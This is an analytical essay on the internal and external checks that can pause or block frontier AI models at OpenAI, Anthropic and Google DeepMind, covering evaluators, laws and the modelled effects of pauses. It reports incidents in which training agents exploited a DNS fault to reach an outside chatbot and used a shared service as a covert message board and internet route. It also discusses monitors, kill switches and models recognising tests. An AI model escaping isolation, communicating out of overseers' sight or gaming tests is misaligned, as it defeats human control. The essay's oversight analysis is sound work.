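Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group is in much the same position as the federal reviewer who can find fault with an AI system but can't block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

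Delaware's statement on OpenAI's restructuring gives that committee power to halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. They secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The committee still depends on company staff to tell it that something is wrong.

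OpenAI's reviews sometimes block a release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But its tests have also missed problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught.

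OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star," so a training run can currently go ahead with less than a full safety case.

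### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

Some dangers require action before the next review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm system for training and testing. Automatic detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

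This is a good rule because the run stops when there is doubt. To keep it going, a researcher has to show that nothing is wrong, which is harder than pointing out that nobody has proved a breach.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models' output also stops.

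People can take much longer to decide. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a fault in the system that turns internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alarm, the 30-minute rule should have ended the job much sooner. Nearly all the delay came before anyone used a switch, so a faster one would hardly have helped.

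OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It also blocked the route at two independent layers of its network.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's latest restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would delay its next training run, pause general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and wait a short time before using new models to help build their successors.

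The delay moves pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident prompted the delay.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to make better AI models. During the wait, staff can still test the model or use it for safety research. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

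These stops are real but voluntary, and the people who imposed them can lift them. Nobody outside the company has to agree before training starts in January.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some features of such an outsider. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and they elect a majority of the board. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing to go public, its seven co-founders, including Amodei, have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single share held through their own company. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

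The Trust can choose most of the directors, and a board can replace a chief executive who ignores it. This power could matter a great deal over a few years, but it is a poor way to stop one dangerous model. The trustees would first have to learn about the problem and then persuade or replace directors, while the training run continued.

Google DeepMind relies mainly on reviews by Google's own councils, an arrangement closer to OpenAI's advisory group than to an outside veto. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels," points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, and it has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

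Promises to stop development are common across the AI industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists commitments to do so if worrying capabilities appear before the right protections are ready. One weakness of these commitments is that the company usually decides whether the capability has appeared and whether the protections are good enough.

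### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now see much more of this evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

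In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

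The public could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that the redactions had affected its findings, and it did so, so readers know that something important is missing.

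OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

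That restriction matters because staff often know about a problem before it appears in any test. An employee who needs the company's permission to talk may say nothing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to close social ties between METR's staff and AI companies' employees, which METR acknowledges, and to a research centre where people from both work. Accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

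Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who represents a regulator that can issue orders. METR can only report. But reporting has some value even without a veto, because it can give other people a reason to act. NPR reported that METR's finding on Anthropic's speed prompted calls for new regulation. Whether those calls lead to regulation depends on what governments are able to do.

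### What governments can block

American AI law mostly requires companies to disclose risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to TensorFeed, but they don't need the state's approval to train or release a model.

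OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers such legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules, which can go beyond them. OpenAI can rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* at any time, as long as it still obeys the law.

The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This power does little about a model that a company in California uses only among its own staff, because that model isn't on the European market.

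Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the US government should be able to block both releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public is unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants a clear administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

Anthropic seemed to want less than that a few weeks earlier. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, whereas Amodei's November essay describes testing by government agencies or organizations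 they license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

The word "imminent" could be the most important one in such a law. The danger from a model under training may be months away and depend on what people later connect it to, so a government might not be able to prove an imminent risk until the best time to stop had passed. But a power to block models on vague grounds would let officials punish a company that had criticized them. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the government power but expects disputed judgement calls under any process, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

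| Who | Formal power | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert teams | Pause a job after an alarm | Yes, during training or testing |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | No, leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee safety and halt releases | Yes |
| Anthropic's executives | Delay training or release | Yes, and they can lift the delay |
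| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect most of Anthropic's directors | Only indirectly |
| Embedded evaluators | Investigate and publish, subject to redaction | No |
| California, under SB 53 | Require published safety frameworks | No |
| European Commission | Act against a model on the EU market | Yes, within that market |

Everyone in the table who can stop a model during training works for the company that is training it.

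### Whether the gates fail together

OpenAI uses four types of protection so that if one fails, another can limit the damage. They are alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A single cause can still make several of them fail at once.

That happened in July 2026, because OpenAI's test agents could all write files to an internal service that stored software components. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agents used the service as a message board and to reach the internet. A designer who counted the agents' isolation from one another and from the internet as two barriers would have overestimated the protection, because both depended on the same service. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems.

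The methods used to make models safe may share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique may well fail to keep a model safe. They ask how far the techniques' failure modes overlap. For example, two techniques that train a model on ratings of its answers can both fail if the model learns to please the raters.

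This analysis describes how techniques could fail, so it can't provide the probability that several will fail in the same model. It can help developers decide which technique to add next. A company that already has three ratings-based methods would probably gain more from one that inspects the model's internal activity than from a fourth ratings-based method.

A model that recognizes when it is being tested can weaken every gate that relies on tests at the same time.

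OpenAI's pause in internal use shows why a company needs evidence besides tests. The model passed its tests, and people using it found the failures. Monitoring real use happens later than testing but is a more independent check, because the model is doing actual work. However, some of the monitors are AI, and OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its isolation, so the problem that AI reviewers tend to miss the same things applies here too.

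The gates also depend on the same decision-maker. A chief executive who badly wants to release a model can overrule the advisory group, set the deadline for the testing team and decide how much computing power the monitors get. An outside veto would fix this more directly than another internal review.

Safety checks at separate companies can fail together, because one company's reckless release could lead another to loosen its rules. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, which gives critics a chance to object.

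### How much time a pause buys

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled how much Anthropic's steps would slow AI progress. They considered two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
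| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei has proposed a wait of that length as a starting point for legislation.

By contrast, they estimate that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think the true figure is slightly higher. The delay has so little effect because staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the January run will benefit from what they learn.

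Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training, so it would be unfair to judge the delay only by those two or three days. Six weeks of work on protecting the model's weights could be very valuable if it prevented their theft, even if the delay didn't slow progress at all. But the delay does very little to give the rest of the world time to prepare.

The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026) finds even this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If extremely powerful AI is six more generations of models away, as Häggström supposes it might be, the waits would add up to 84 days at most. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when they should stop.

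Reviews have to keep up with the models they examine. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) uses the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models' horizon grows by these amounts during a review or wait:

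| Length of review or wait | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 30% |
| 60 days | 46% |
| 90 days | 77% |

A two-week review therefore covers a model close to the frontier, but by the end of a three-month review, the company's newest model may be well ahead of the one under review. This is a reason to hold back the next model until the review ends, since otherwise reviewers will always be studying the previous one. However, the time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can do, and danger may rise faster or slower than task length.

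Reviews and alarms also use resources all the time, even if nobody orders a pause. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, but far less than it would lose by shutting down a whole research programme for two weeks, which it has already had to do for some of its reinforcement learning.

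### If one company stops alone

The main argument against a pause is that rivals keep going. A company that stops loses ground, customers and perhaps staff. If a less careful company takes the lead, the pause may have made the world less safe. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground.

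An example shows when the argument works. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being first to build some dangerous kind of AI, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Its careless rival has a 40% chance of being first, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk of catastrophe is 3.2%. A pause would halve the careful company's risk to 1%, but make the rival more likely to be first.

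The pause still reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below 55%. If the pause cuts the careful company's risk only to 1.8%, the rival's chance has to stay below about 44%. So a company should worry less about losing some of its lead than about pausing without a good plan for using the time.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic should lose little of its lead in those capabilities, and the pause also seems a weak way to slow AI. Anthropic could still lose sales if customers have to wait for its next model.

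Amodei's main reply to the competition argument is that companies also copy one another's good behaviour. He calls this a "race to the top" and says rivals take an interest in a safety practice once job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. This has some recent support, since Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and OpenAI announced its own in November, although with less access.

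The influence can also go the other way. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's August slowdown came days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. He gave other reasons for the change, so OpenAI's example may have had little influence.

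Copying is unlikely to be enough when a practice becomes very expensive. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will want growth. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by AI developers, together with government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing, but it has left the exact thresholds open.

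Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants both coordination with China on safety and limits on chip exports. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

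The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a year of extra work is enough, the United States might be able to use its lead to do that work without an agreement with anyone. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than any lead. Neither can prove how long it will take, but Amodei's plan fails badly if it takes five years, while an unnecessary agreement would mainly delay AI's benefits. People would die because of that delay if AI would otherwise have cured their diseases sooner.

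Any agreement to pause needs someone to check that rivals are keeping it. METR is already an evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm that each had stopped training without revealing either company's secrets to the other. That would answer part of the competition argument, because neither company would have to guess whether its rival had paused. But both would be relying on the same small nonprofit, which can see only what each company agrees to show it.
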